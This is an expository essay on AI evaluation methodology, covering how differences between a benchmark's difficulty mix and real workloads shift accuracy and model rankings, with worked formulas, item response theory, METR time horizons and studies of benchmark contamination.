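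An item's difficulty also depends on who answers it, whereas a patient's true blood glucose is the same whichever meter a doctor uses. An item can be hard for people and easy for a language model. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short written answers, found that the systems did not reliably perform worse on questions that human markers disagreed on. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), language models' estimates of how hard exam questions were for students agreed more closely with one another than with the students' results. Strata based on human difficulty may therefore be poor predictors of where a model will fail.

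The third difference is that developers train models towards the tests. Publishing a study's list of patients doesn't change a dipstick's chemistry, but a published benchmark can influence the next model or end up in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' results on 89 programming tasks with their results on altered versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

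The same paper has more direct evidence from four base models, which have not yet had their final stages of training. After answering a test question, some of them went on to write out other questions from the same test with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average of the four over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When the researchers gave no credit for any item a model had reproduced, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. This adjustment is severe, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. But an accuracy curve measured on leaked items partly reflects memory, and it will be too high for new tasks of the same difficulty.

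### The formula

Suppose a benchmark has K strata. Let wₖ be the share of its items in stratum k, and let aₖ be the system's accuracy there. The benchmark score is

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K = Σ wₖaₖ.

Let vₖ be the share of tasks in stratum k in the target mix. If the system has the same accuracy in each stratum as before, its accuracy in use is

T = Σ vₖaₖ.

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap that the change of mix produces:

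T − S = Σ (vₖ − wₖ)aₖ.

Each stratum contributes to the accuracy gap by the change in its share multiplied by its accuracy. For the imaginary Model A, the share of easy tasks falls by 0.4 and the share of hard tasks rises by 0.4. The gap is therefore −0.4 × 98 + 0.4 × 40 = −23.2 percentage points, the same as the figure from counting tasks.

The changes in share add up to zero because each mix adds up to 100%. If accuracy is the same in every stratum, the gains and losses cancel and there is no gap. The more steeply accuracy falls with difficulty, the more a shift towards hard tasks lowers overall accuracy. The table shows three imaginary systems that all score 85% on a benchmark with 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard items. In deployment, 20% of tasks are easy, 30% are medium and 50% are hard.

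| Accuracy curve | Easy | Medium | Hard | Benchmark | In use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Gentle | 90% | 80% | 70% | 85.0% | 77.0% | −8.0 |
| Steep | 97% | 80% | 28% | 85.0% | 57.4% | −27.6 |

A buyer who saw only the benchmark scores could not tell these systems apart. Accuracy on medium items does not affect the gap here, because their share is 30% in both mixes.

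The mix can also change without changing the score. Suppose a system gets 90% of easy, 70% of medium and 50% of hard items right. If a fifth of the workload moves out of the medium stratum, half of it to easy and half to hard, the 20-point gain on one half cancels the 20-point loss on the other. In general, the gap cannot exceed the share of the workload that changes stratum multiplied by the difference between the system's highest and lowest accuracy. Model A reaches this limit because 40% of its workload moves between the strata where its accuracy is highest and lowest, which differ by 58 points.

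Accuracy does not always fall as difficulty rises, and the formula does not require it to. *AraLingBench A Human-Annotated Benchmark for Evaluating Arabic Linguistic Capabilities* (2025) reports a median accuracy across models of 58% on questions that people had labelled easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, got 50.0% of the medium questions right and 73.1% of the hard ones, so it would score higher on a mix with more hard questions and fewer medium ones. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that a small reasoning model's accuracy in Swahili rose from 4.5% on low-difficulty problems to 35.7% on harder ones. The model had largely stopped using Swahili on the harder problems, and it may have done better by switching to a language it handles well.

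A flat curve may therefore mean that the system is equally accurate on easy and hard work, or that the labels fail to capture what makes work hard for the system. In the second case, the formula predicts no gap, but accuracy can still fall sharply if the work contains more of what is hard for the system.

### When the ranking changes

A different mix can also change which of two models is better, which buyers often care about more than the exact score. For example, Model B might get fewer easy items right than Model A (90% versus 98%) but more hard ones (60% versus 40%).

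| Share of easy tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (benchmark) | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| 71.4% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| 40% (company's use) | 63.2% | 72.0% |

Model A beats Model B by 2.4 points on the benchmark but trails it by 8.8 points in deployment. Model B is 8 points less accurate on easy tasks and 20 points more accurate on hard ones, so if a share e of the tasks is easy, Model B's overall lead is 20(1 − e) − 8e points. The lead is zero when e is 20/28, or about 71%, and Model B is ahead whenever e is lower. A company that chose Model A because of its benchmark score would get 368 mistakes per 1,000 tasks, compared with 280 from Model B.

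The order can flip only if the two accuracy curves cross. A model that is ahead in every stratum stays ahead under every mix, although the size of its lead may change.

It is harder to say how often real curves cross. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with the simplest form of item response theory, a statistical model that infers systems' ability and items' difficulty together from which systems solved which items. Here, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice items. The more able system is therefore ahead at every level of difficulty, so if the model were exactly right, changing the difficulty mix could not reverse a ranking.

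In real results, the system with the better overall record sometimes does worse on individual items. Sun and colleagues compared pairs of systems item by item and found such reversals in 4% of comparisons on the mathematics test AIME24 and 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since each system attempted each MedQA question only four times. Reversals spread evenly across the difficulty scale would also leave the ranking unchanged. They matter when they are concentrated at one end of the scale, as they are for Models A and B.

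An experiment on eight mathematics benchmarks suggests that difficulty mix can affect how models rank. Sun and colleagues removed items from each benchmark until the rest were spread more evenly over the difficulty scale. They then measured how closely the ranking of 12 models matched their ranking on the other seven benchmarks, using a correlation in which 1 means an identical order. For Minerva-Math, which has 272 problems, agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.79, while random subsets of the same size reached only 0.65. Average agreement over all eight benchmarks rose from 0.89 to 0.93, and agreement did not change for three of them. Difficulty mix therefore distorted one ranking badly and most of the others only slightly. Because the experiment compared benchmarks only with each other, it does not establish which ranking would hold in deployment.

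Weighting prompts by something other than difficulty can also reorder models. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) reweighted the prompts in four benchmarks according to how closely models' results on them were correlated. Scores changed by up to 10%, and models shifted by as many as five places in a ranking of 14.

### How different can two mixes be before a ranking flips?

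Sun and colleagues prove a bound on how much a change in difficulty mix can change one model's lead over another. The bound depends on how different the two mixes are and how quickly the lead changes with difficulty.

The Wasserstein distance measures how much the benchmark's difficulty mix differs from the target mix. Difficulty runs from 0 for the easiest items to 1 for the hardest, and the benchmark's mix can be turned into the target mix by moving items along this scale. Each move is counted as the share of items moved multiplied by how far they move. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns one mix into the other.

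The Wasserstein distance between two lists of equal length is the average difference between their items when both lists are sorted by difficulty and paired in order. If five benchmark items have difficulties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and five tasks in use have difficulties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the distance is 0.24. This measure gives a move from easy to very hard more weight than a move from easy to medium, whereas counting how many items changed stratum would treat the two moves the same.

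The other ingredient is a smoothness condition, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Let Δ(z) be one model's lead over the other on items of difficulty z. The condition is that for any two difficulties y and z,

|Δ(z) − Δ(y)| ≤ L × |z − y|.

L limits how fast the lead can change with difficulty. If L is 50 percentage points per unit of difficulty, the lead can differ by at most 5 points between two items that are 0.1 apart in difficulty.

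Sliding a share of items a distance d along the scale changes the lead on those items by at most L × d. Summing over all the moves shows that the lead on the benchmark and the lead in use can differ by at most L × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance. If either lead is larger than L × W, the same model must be ahead both on the benchmark and in use. This is more useful to a buyer when applied to the benchmark lead, which the buyer knows.

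For Models A and B, we can place easy items at difficulty 0.25 and hard items at 0.75, and assume that the lead changes at a steady rate. Model B's lead rises from −8 to +20 points over a distance of 0.5, so L is 56 points per unit of difficulty. The company's mix moves 40% of the tasks by 0.5, so W is 0.2. L × W is therefore 11.2 points, and Model A's benchmark lead of 2.4 points is far too small to guarantee that it stays ahead. On the company's mix, Model A trails by 8.8 points, a change of exactly 11.2.

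If the benchmark instead had 60% easy items, only 20% of the tasks would move, W would be 0.1, and the bound would be 5.6 points. Model B's 8.8-point lead in deployment exceeds that bound, so Model B must also lead on this benchmark, and it does, by 78.0% to 74.8%.

Sun and colleagues put MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, at a distance of 0.164 from an even spread of difficulty. For two models whose lead changed as fast as in this example, a benchmark lead of less than about 9 points would not guarantee that the same model would lead on a test with evenly spread difficulty.

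A change in difficulty mix can greatly lower two models' scores without changing which one ranks higher. L depends on the difference between the two models' curves, so it can be small even when both curves are steep. If one model is 5 points ahead at every level of difficulty, L is zero and the ranking stays the same, though both models may score 20 points lower in deployment.

To know L in the bound, an evaluator needs both models' accuracy curves, but with those curves and the target mix they can calculate both accuracies directly with the formula. The bound is more useful for judging roughly how large a lead has to be when L is a guess. It is also a worst-case bound, so if one model suddenly starts to fail at a certain difficulty, for instance because the tasks become too long for it, L is very large and the bound guarantees nothing, even if few tasks are near that difficulty.

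Chance widens the margin further. Sun and colleagues extend the bound to scores from n items with k attempts per item. At 95% confidence, the extra margin is the square root of 2 × ln(40)/(nk). For 500 items with one attempt each, this adds about 12 points, even if the two mixes are identical. With four attempts per item, it adds about 6 points. These margins are conservative because the proof ignores how much the results actually vary.

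### The equal-difficulty assumption

All these calculations apply the benchmark accuracy in each stratum to deployment tasks. This is valid only if items of equal difficulty are alike in both settings.

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, state that a system has the same accuracy curve in both settings if p(μ|h), the probability of drawing item μ from among the items of difficulty h, is the same in both for every item and every difficulty. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the formula requires only that the average accuracy in each stratum match. But an evaluator who does not know a system's accuracy on the new tasks cannot check those averages directly, and the best reason to expect them to match is that the items are similar.

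Suppose the hard items in a benchmark are long calculations and the hard tasks in an office are contracts with ambiguous clauses. Both sets may reasonably be called "hard", but a model could get 70% of one and 30% of the other right. In educational testing, an item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) raises a similar concern about translated benchmarks, where an item's difficulty may change with the language.

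### A test on small image models

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the calculation on benchmarks they had made harder. They used three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They measured each image's difficulty as the average error of a set of earlier models on it, and divided the difficulty scale into five strata.

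They set aside a quarter of each collection as the original dataset. For the simplest hardened dataset, they combined images from the original distribution with an equal number of the hardest images from the remaining three quarters. They then trained a convolutional network, which is designed for images, and a plain network on the hardened data. They measured each network's accuracy in every stratum of the hardened test set and averaged the results, weighting each stratum by its share of the original dataset. They then tested the same networks on the original dataset to see whether this average matched their measured accuracy.

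The convolutional network classified 69.05% of the hardened CIFAR10 test set correctly. Reweighting to the original difficulty mix gave an estimate of 76.42%, and the measured accuracy on that mix was 76.69%. Reweighting thus accounted for all but 0.3 points of the 7.6-point gap. The table shows this result and some of the others.

| Images and network | How the researchers chose hard images | Hardened set | Recovered for original mix | Measured on original mix |
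|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, convolutional | Hardest | 69.05% | 76.42% | 76.69% |
| CIFAR10, plain | Hardest | 26.60% | 33.58% | 33.84% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | Hardest | 80.21% | 90.13% | 90.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | Hardest | 57.34% | 74.32% | 75.08% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | Hardest, equal numbers per class | 70.51% | 78.17% | 76.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | Hardest, equal numbers per class | 65.41% | 78.75% | 74.97% |

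When the researchers took the hardest images regardless of class, the recovered figure was within 0.8 points of the measured one for both networks on all three collections. It was less accurate when they took equal numbers of hard images from each class, such as each type of clothing. For the plain network on Fashion-MNIST, the recovered figure was 78.75% and the measured one 74.97%.

The balanced selection broke the equal-difficulty assumption. If most of the hard images in the original dataset belong to a few classes, equalizing the class sizes changes which images make up the hard strata. The network's accuracy on the new selection then differs from its accuracy on the old one, even though the difficulty labels are the same. The reweighted estimate was still closer than the uncorrected score of 65.41%, off by 3.8 points rather than 9.6.

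The experiment also separates the effect of a harder test from the effect of harder training data. On the original CIFAR10 test, a convolutional network trained on the original data and one trained on hardened data differed by only 0.4 points. The first scored 77.11% on that test, while the second scored 69.05% on the hardened test, so most of this 8-point gap comes from the harder test. For the plain network, training on hardened data did reduce accuracy on the original test, from 43.24% to 33.84%.

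An accuracy curve therefore describes only one trained version of a model, and an evaluator has to measure it again after further training. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found a similar dependence in language models. After training on items from one range of difficulty, the models improved less on ranges further from it.

These results show that the arithmetic works when the assumption holds, but they give little evidence of how often it holds. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues drew the hard images and the original ones from the same collection, so in the simplest case the images in each stratum were alike by design. A company's tasks come from a different pool than a benchmark's items. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with at most about 2.5 million parameters.

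### The same difficulty, but different accuracy

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption on language models. They wrote 1,205 new problems to match the number of solution steps and the size of the answers in GSM8k, a public benchmark that many developers were using. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

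When the difficulty mixes match, the formula predicts no gap. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets, but some others did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. For those models, a GSM8k problem and a new problem of equal difficulty were not equivalent, because only the GSM8k problem could have been in the training data.

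Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, so the match may be imperfect. But a mismatch is unlikely to explain the drops, since people found the new problems slightly easier, if anything.

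## How difficulty is measured

Zhang and colleagues matched their new problems to the old ones by counting solution steps. Step count is one of several proxies for difficulty, and the strata, the accuracy curve and the target mix all depend on which proxy is chosen. Because difficulty is not a physical quantity, evaluators have to infer it from people's judgements, people's performance or models' results.

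| Measure | What the evaluator collects | Result for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Judgements by people who know the subject | A grade such as easy, medium or hard |
| Human success rate | Answers from a sample of people | Share of people who get it right |
| Human completion time | Timed attempts by skilled people | Minutes or hours |
| Model failure rate | Answers from a set of models | Share of models that get it wrong |
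| Item response theory | Answers from models or people, fitted to a formula | A position on a scale that also holds the test-takers' abilities |
| Rated demands | Ratings against written descriptions | A level for each kind of demand |

### Expert labels and human success rates

Expert labels are inexpensive, and test designers can get them before anyone attempts an item. But the labels are predictions, and even the number of possible answers can make them wrong. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial and physical reasoning about images, orders its questions by intended difficulty, from direct observation to a "what if" version of the previous question. Yet every model scored higher on the fifth question than on the fourth. The fifth has fewer possible answers, so a model that ignored the image and always gave the most common answer would get 41.4% right, compared with 27.5% on the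 fourth.

Suppose a model solves 30% of the fourth questions and 20% of the fifth, and gives the most common answer to the rest. It will score about 49% on the fourth and 53% on the fifth, because the most common answer is right more often on the fifth. When the researchers corrected the scores for the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, the intended order returned.

Human success rates measure difficulty by people's actual results instead of an expert's prediction. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) points out that these rates depend on who is sampled. Engineering students and retired lawyers, for example, would have very different success rates on the same physics questions.

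Small samples of people also make difficulty estimates noisy. The human baseline for SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, is 83.7%, based on nine people. An average over all the questions can still be informative, but a difficulty scale needs a figure for each question. If seven of nine people get a question right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 45% to 94%, which is too wide to assign the question to a difficulty stratum.

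### From failure rates to item response theory

Developers often have many model results but no human ones, so the easiest measure of difficulty to compute is the share of models that fail an item. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues used a version of this measure for their images. Sun and colleagues object that the share also depends on how capable the models are. An item that half of a weak group of models fail may be trivial for a stronger group.

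Item response theory separates the two. In its one-parameter model, each system has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A system of ability 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 1, a 73% chance at difficulty 0, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The table adds a weaker and a stronger system.

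| Ability | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |

Systems of ability −1 fail the first item 73% of the time and systems of ability 3 fail it 5% of the time, but the item's difficulty is 0 for both groups. A system's ability likewise stays the same when the difficulty mix changes, but its accuracy changes. If 80% of the items have difficulty 0 and 20% have difficulty 2, the system of ability 1 scores 64%. If the shares are 40% and 60%, it scores 45%.

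Evaluators do not know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so they look for values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers probable. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every value would not change any prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and values from two separate analyses are comparable only if the analyses share some systems or items.

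When every model attempts every item, the one-parameter item response model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. It also estimates how far apart the items are in difficulty, and it keeps difficulties comparable when different models have attempted different items.

### Guessing and discrimination

The one-parameter model implies that a very weak system almost never gets a hard item right, which is false for multiple-choice questions. ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, uses a fuller formula, which Brant and colleagues give as

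P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

The guessing parameter c is the chance that a test-taker with almost no ability answers an item correctly. For an item with five equally plausible options, it is about 0.2. With c = 0.2 and a = 1, a system of ability 1 gets an item of difficulty 2 right 42% of the time, compared with 27% if c were 0. Ignoring guessing would lower the item's estimated difficulty from 2 to 1.3.

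The other new parameter, a, is called discrimination. It measures how sharply success rises with ability. When discrimination varies between items, which of two items is harder can depend on the system answering, so a single ranking from easiest to hardest may not hold for every system. Suppose item X has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, item Y has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, and neither can be answered correctly by guessing. A weak system with ability −2 gets X right 27% of the time and Y 1% of the time, while a strong system with ability 3 gets X right 82% of the time and Y 99%.

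### The circularity of calibrating on models

If an evaluator uses models' answers to measure difficulty and then uses that difficulty to explain models' answers, the reasoning can become circular. In the extreme case, the evaluator calls an item easy if Model A solved it and hard if it didn't. Model A's accuracy is then 100% on easy items and 0% on hard ones, even if all the items are alike and its failures were pure chance. Using a dozen models weakens this effect, but each model's answers still affect the difficulty ratings used to evaluate it.

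Evaluators can avoid this by leaving the systems they test out of the calibration. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, excluded the six models they planned to test, along with their close relatives. Sun and colleagues kept all 12 of their models but found that the difficulty estimates were stable when they dropped one model at a time.

Neither precaution helps if all the calibration models share a weakness. If none of them reads charts well, chart questions will be labeled hard, and they will keep that label even if a later model reads charts easily. The choice of models also limits the range of the scale. When every model solves an item, the results show that it is easy for this group but not how easy. Sun and colleagues therefore chose models of very different strength, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside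 a model).

### Ability in place of raw accuracy

Hofmann and colleagues also measured the effect of reporting estimated ability instead of accuracy. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 stages of its training.

After each answer, a program re-estimated the model's ability and chose the unused item that would give the most information about it. An item's information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the model's chance of success. For a given a, this is largest when p is 50%, and at 95% it is only about a fifth as large. Weak models therefore receive easy items and strong models receive hard ones. Both get roughly half their items right, so raw accuracy would be useless on such a test.

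To check validity, Hofmann and colleagues used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 10 items per benchmark, the predicted ranks were off by an average of 20.0 places using an earlier method of choosing items and 10.1 using the new method. With 50 items, the errors were 15.2 and 8.8. Scores also fluctuated less from one stage of training to the next with the new method. They attribute the better predictions to the ability scale and the smaller fluctuations to the choice of items.

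The check compared benchmarks with each other, so it doesn't show how well ability predicts performance in deployment. A buyer also can't tell from an ability of 1.4 how many tasks will go wrong. To estimate that, the evaluator has to convert ability back into accuracy by averaging the predicted chances of success over the difficulties in the target mix.

### Human time and the time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in hours and minutes. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

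Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for METR's set of 228 software tasks. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value. AI systems then attempted the same tasks several times, and a program marked the results. METR's original analysis fits a curve to each system's results:

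log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here t is the human time and p is the system's chance of success. A more able system has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time t doubles. Nguyen and Fithian treat the method as an application of item response theory that uses human time as the difficulty scale. The curve plots accuracy against human time, and the horizon is the time at which it crosses 50%.

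The 50% horizon alone is little guide to performance on tasks that need high reliability, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If the formula holds, these two points determine the curve, and GPT-5 would succeed on eight-hour tasks about 26% of the time and have a 99% horizon of about half a minute.

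Horizons have grown quickly since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take people 27 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is about 5 hours and its 99% horizon is about 6 minutes.

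Borrowing GPT-5's slope is a rough method, but it has some support. Nguyen and Fithian found that the formula predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures when all systems shared one β than when each had its own. The 99% figure is still a long extrapolation. A company that can accept one failure in a hundred needs tests on many short tasks, because a 50% horizon gives almost no direct evidence about 99% reliability.

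### Where human time misleads

Nguyen and Fithian inferred from the results of 26 AI systems how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, accuracy should fall little when a workload shifts from 5-minute to 20-minute tasks, but may fall a lot when it shifts from one-hour to four-hour tasks.

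The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more reliable than any one horizon.

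Measurement is hardest for long tasks. In the set that METR (2026) released in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. As a result, the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports it as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November tests added much longer tasks.

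A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR's original tasks all involved software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use because AI abilities differ greatly between types of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November tests included work that requires judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't predict how well a model will do a day's work that requires judgement.

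### Rated demands

Time, failure rates and item response theory indicate how hard an item is but not why. Rated demands are based on what makes an item hard. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a system that finds paths through mazes. The tester can report the largest maze the system reliably solves instead of the percentage of mazes it solves. Adding a hundred small mazes to the test would not change that maximum size. But the tester first has to know which features make a maze difficult, and size may be only one of them.

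In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a set of 18 scales for rating what a test item demands of a language model. The scales cover demands such as attention, quantitative reasoning and subject knowledge, and a written rubric defines the levels of each one. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each item. Evaluators can then plot a system's accuracy against these ratings, with a separate curve for each demand.

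Rubric-based difficulty ratings do not depend on which systems solved the item, so they avoid the circularity of calibrating difficulty on model results. They fail if the rubrics omit whatever causes the errors, or if the model applying the rubrics rates the items incorrectly.

### Do AI systems fail on what people find hard?

Difficulty measured on people is useful for AI evaluation only if AI systems tend to fail where people do. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues tested this on the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families of language models. The models made more errors on tasks that people expected to be harder, but even the larger models made some errors in every range of easy tasks.

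Models have improved a lot since then, and the mismatch on easy questions has shrunk but not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers built the questions from ones that at least one model had failed. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

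The questions come in groups of four close variants. The average for the same five models fell to 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance on each try gets four independent tries all right only 89% of the time. Given several attempts, all five models found a correct answer in every group, so the problem was mostly inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

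Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A human difficulty scale would class all 544 questions as easy. But a model seldom misses the text questions and misses the visual ones more often, so its accuracy on these easy questions depends on the proportions of the two.

The same questions can also be harder for both people and models, but by different amounts. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning about scenes before and after a movement. Some questions ask about relations, such as which of two objects is closer, and others, such as how many objects are near another one, require judging distance.

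| | Relations | Distance | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% | 15.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 89.5% | 80.6% | 8.9 points |

People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. It suggests that human success rates would rank the questions in the right order of difficulty for these models but exaggerate the effect of a shift towards distance questions. Some of the human errors also had a cause specific to people. On depth questions where the movement changed the answer, people got only 54% right, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement.

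### Models as judges of difficulty

Collecting human results is expensive, so evaluators might ask a language model how hard an item is for people. Brant and colleagues tested this on 1,031 ENEM questions from 2017 to 2022, whose official difficulties come from students' exam results. Ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each question from 1 to 10.

The best model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the official difficulties, where 1 would be an identical order. All ten models rated the questions too easy, most by about one point and o3 by about three. Rating every question at the average difficulty would have given a smaller typical error than any model's, but it would not have shown which questions were harder.

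Adding a constant to a model's difficulty ratings corrects their general optimism but doesn't change the order of the questions. If ratings and difficulties are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.37 means that only about half the questions a model rates in the hardest third belong there, compared with a third by chance. Grouping questions by these ratings would therefore make accuracy seem to fall less with difficulty than it does, which would hide part of the effect of a change in difficulty mix.

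The models were at a disadvantage because they worked from English translations and written descriptions of the diagrams, which left out some information. Students found mathematics questions with visual material easier than those without, while the models rated the two kinds about equally difficult. The models were also predicting students' difficulties, a different task from applying a detailed rubric such as ADeLe's.

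### One scale or several?

An item can be hard because it is long, requires obscure knowledge or involves a picture, and it can have any of these features without the others. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated environments for AI agents that carry out experiments, shows the effect of length. Its third level has more stages than its second, though the individual stages are no harder, and older records drop out of the text that the agent can see. On group testing problems, a model labelled Flash succeeded 100% of the time at the first level, 96% at the second and 6% at the third. A scale based on the difficulty of single stages would have predicted almost no change between the second and third levels.

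Evaluators do not always need many dimensions. Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate one-dimensional item response model for each benchmark worked best for their purpose. Models with several abilities did worse, as did a single scale across all six benchmarks.

A single difficulty scale can therefore support claims about one kind of work if the sources of difficulty occur in similar proportions on the benchmark and in use. This is the equal-difficulty assumption, which can fail if, for example, most hard items on the benchmark are obscure but most hard items in use are long.

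Difficulty levels can be divided further by kind of demand, for example by separating long items from obscure ones, but each division leaves fewer items in each group. A 500-item benchmark with five levels of difficulty and three kinds of demand has about 33 items in each of its 15 groups. If a model gets half of a group right, the 95% margin of error for that group is about 17 percentage points either way. It therefore makes sense to split a group only where there is reason to expect a large difference in accuracy, as there is between text and image items in Humanity's Last Exam.

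## Where the two difficulty mixes come from

Any difficulty scale has to describe both the benchmark mix and the deployment mix, which different people shape for different reasons. Test designers choose items that challenge current models or distinguish between them. The deployment mix depends on which tasks users give the model, which ones other software handles first, and which ones people do themselves.

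### Questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is hard because of how its questions were chosen. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions, attracted partly by a $500,000 prize pool. Several leading models tried each question before any reviewer saw it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Expert reviewers then narrowed these down to the final set.

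The organisers call the resulting low scores "partially by design". GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 8.0%, while leading models at the time scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. Neither figure measures how often those models were right in ordinary use.

The scores were above zero because models are inconsistent and sometimes solve a question they failed before. For example, if a model tries 1,000 submitted questions once each and the designers keep only the ones it fails, the model may still solve some of those when it tries them again.

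| Model's chance of success | Questions submitted | Questions kept | Expected right on second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 9.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 390 | 129.5 |

The model's accuracy on all the submitted questions is 61%. The 390 that remain were kept because the model failed them, so its accuracy on them is 0% on the first try, and it is 33% on the second. Half of the 390 are questions the model usually or often solves but happened to miss. Fewer such questions get through when several models all have to fail, as they did for HLE. HLE's organisers kept the ones that got through, and warn that small changes in accuracy near zero are weak evidence of progress.

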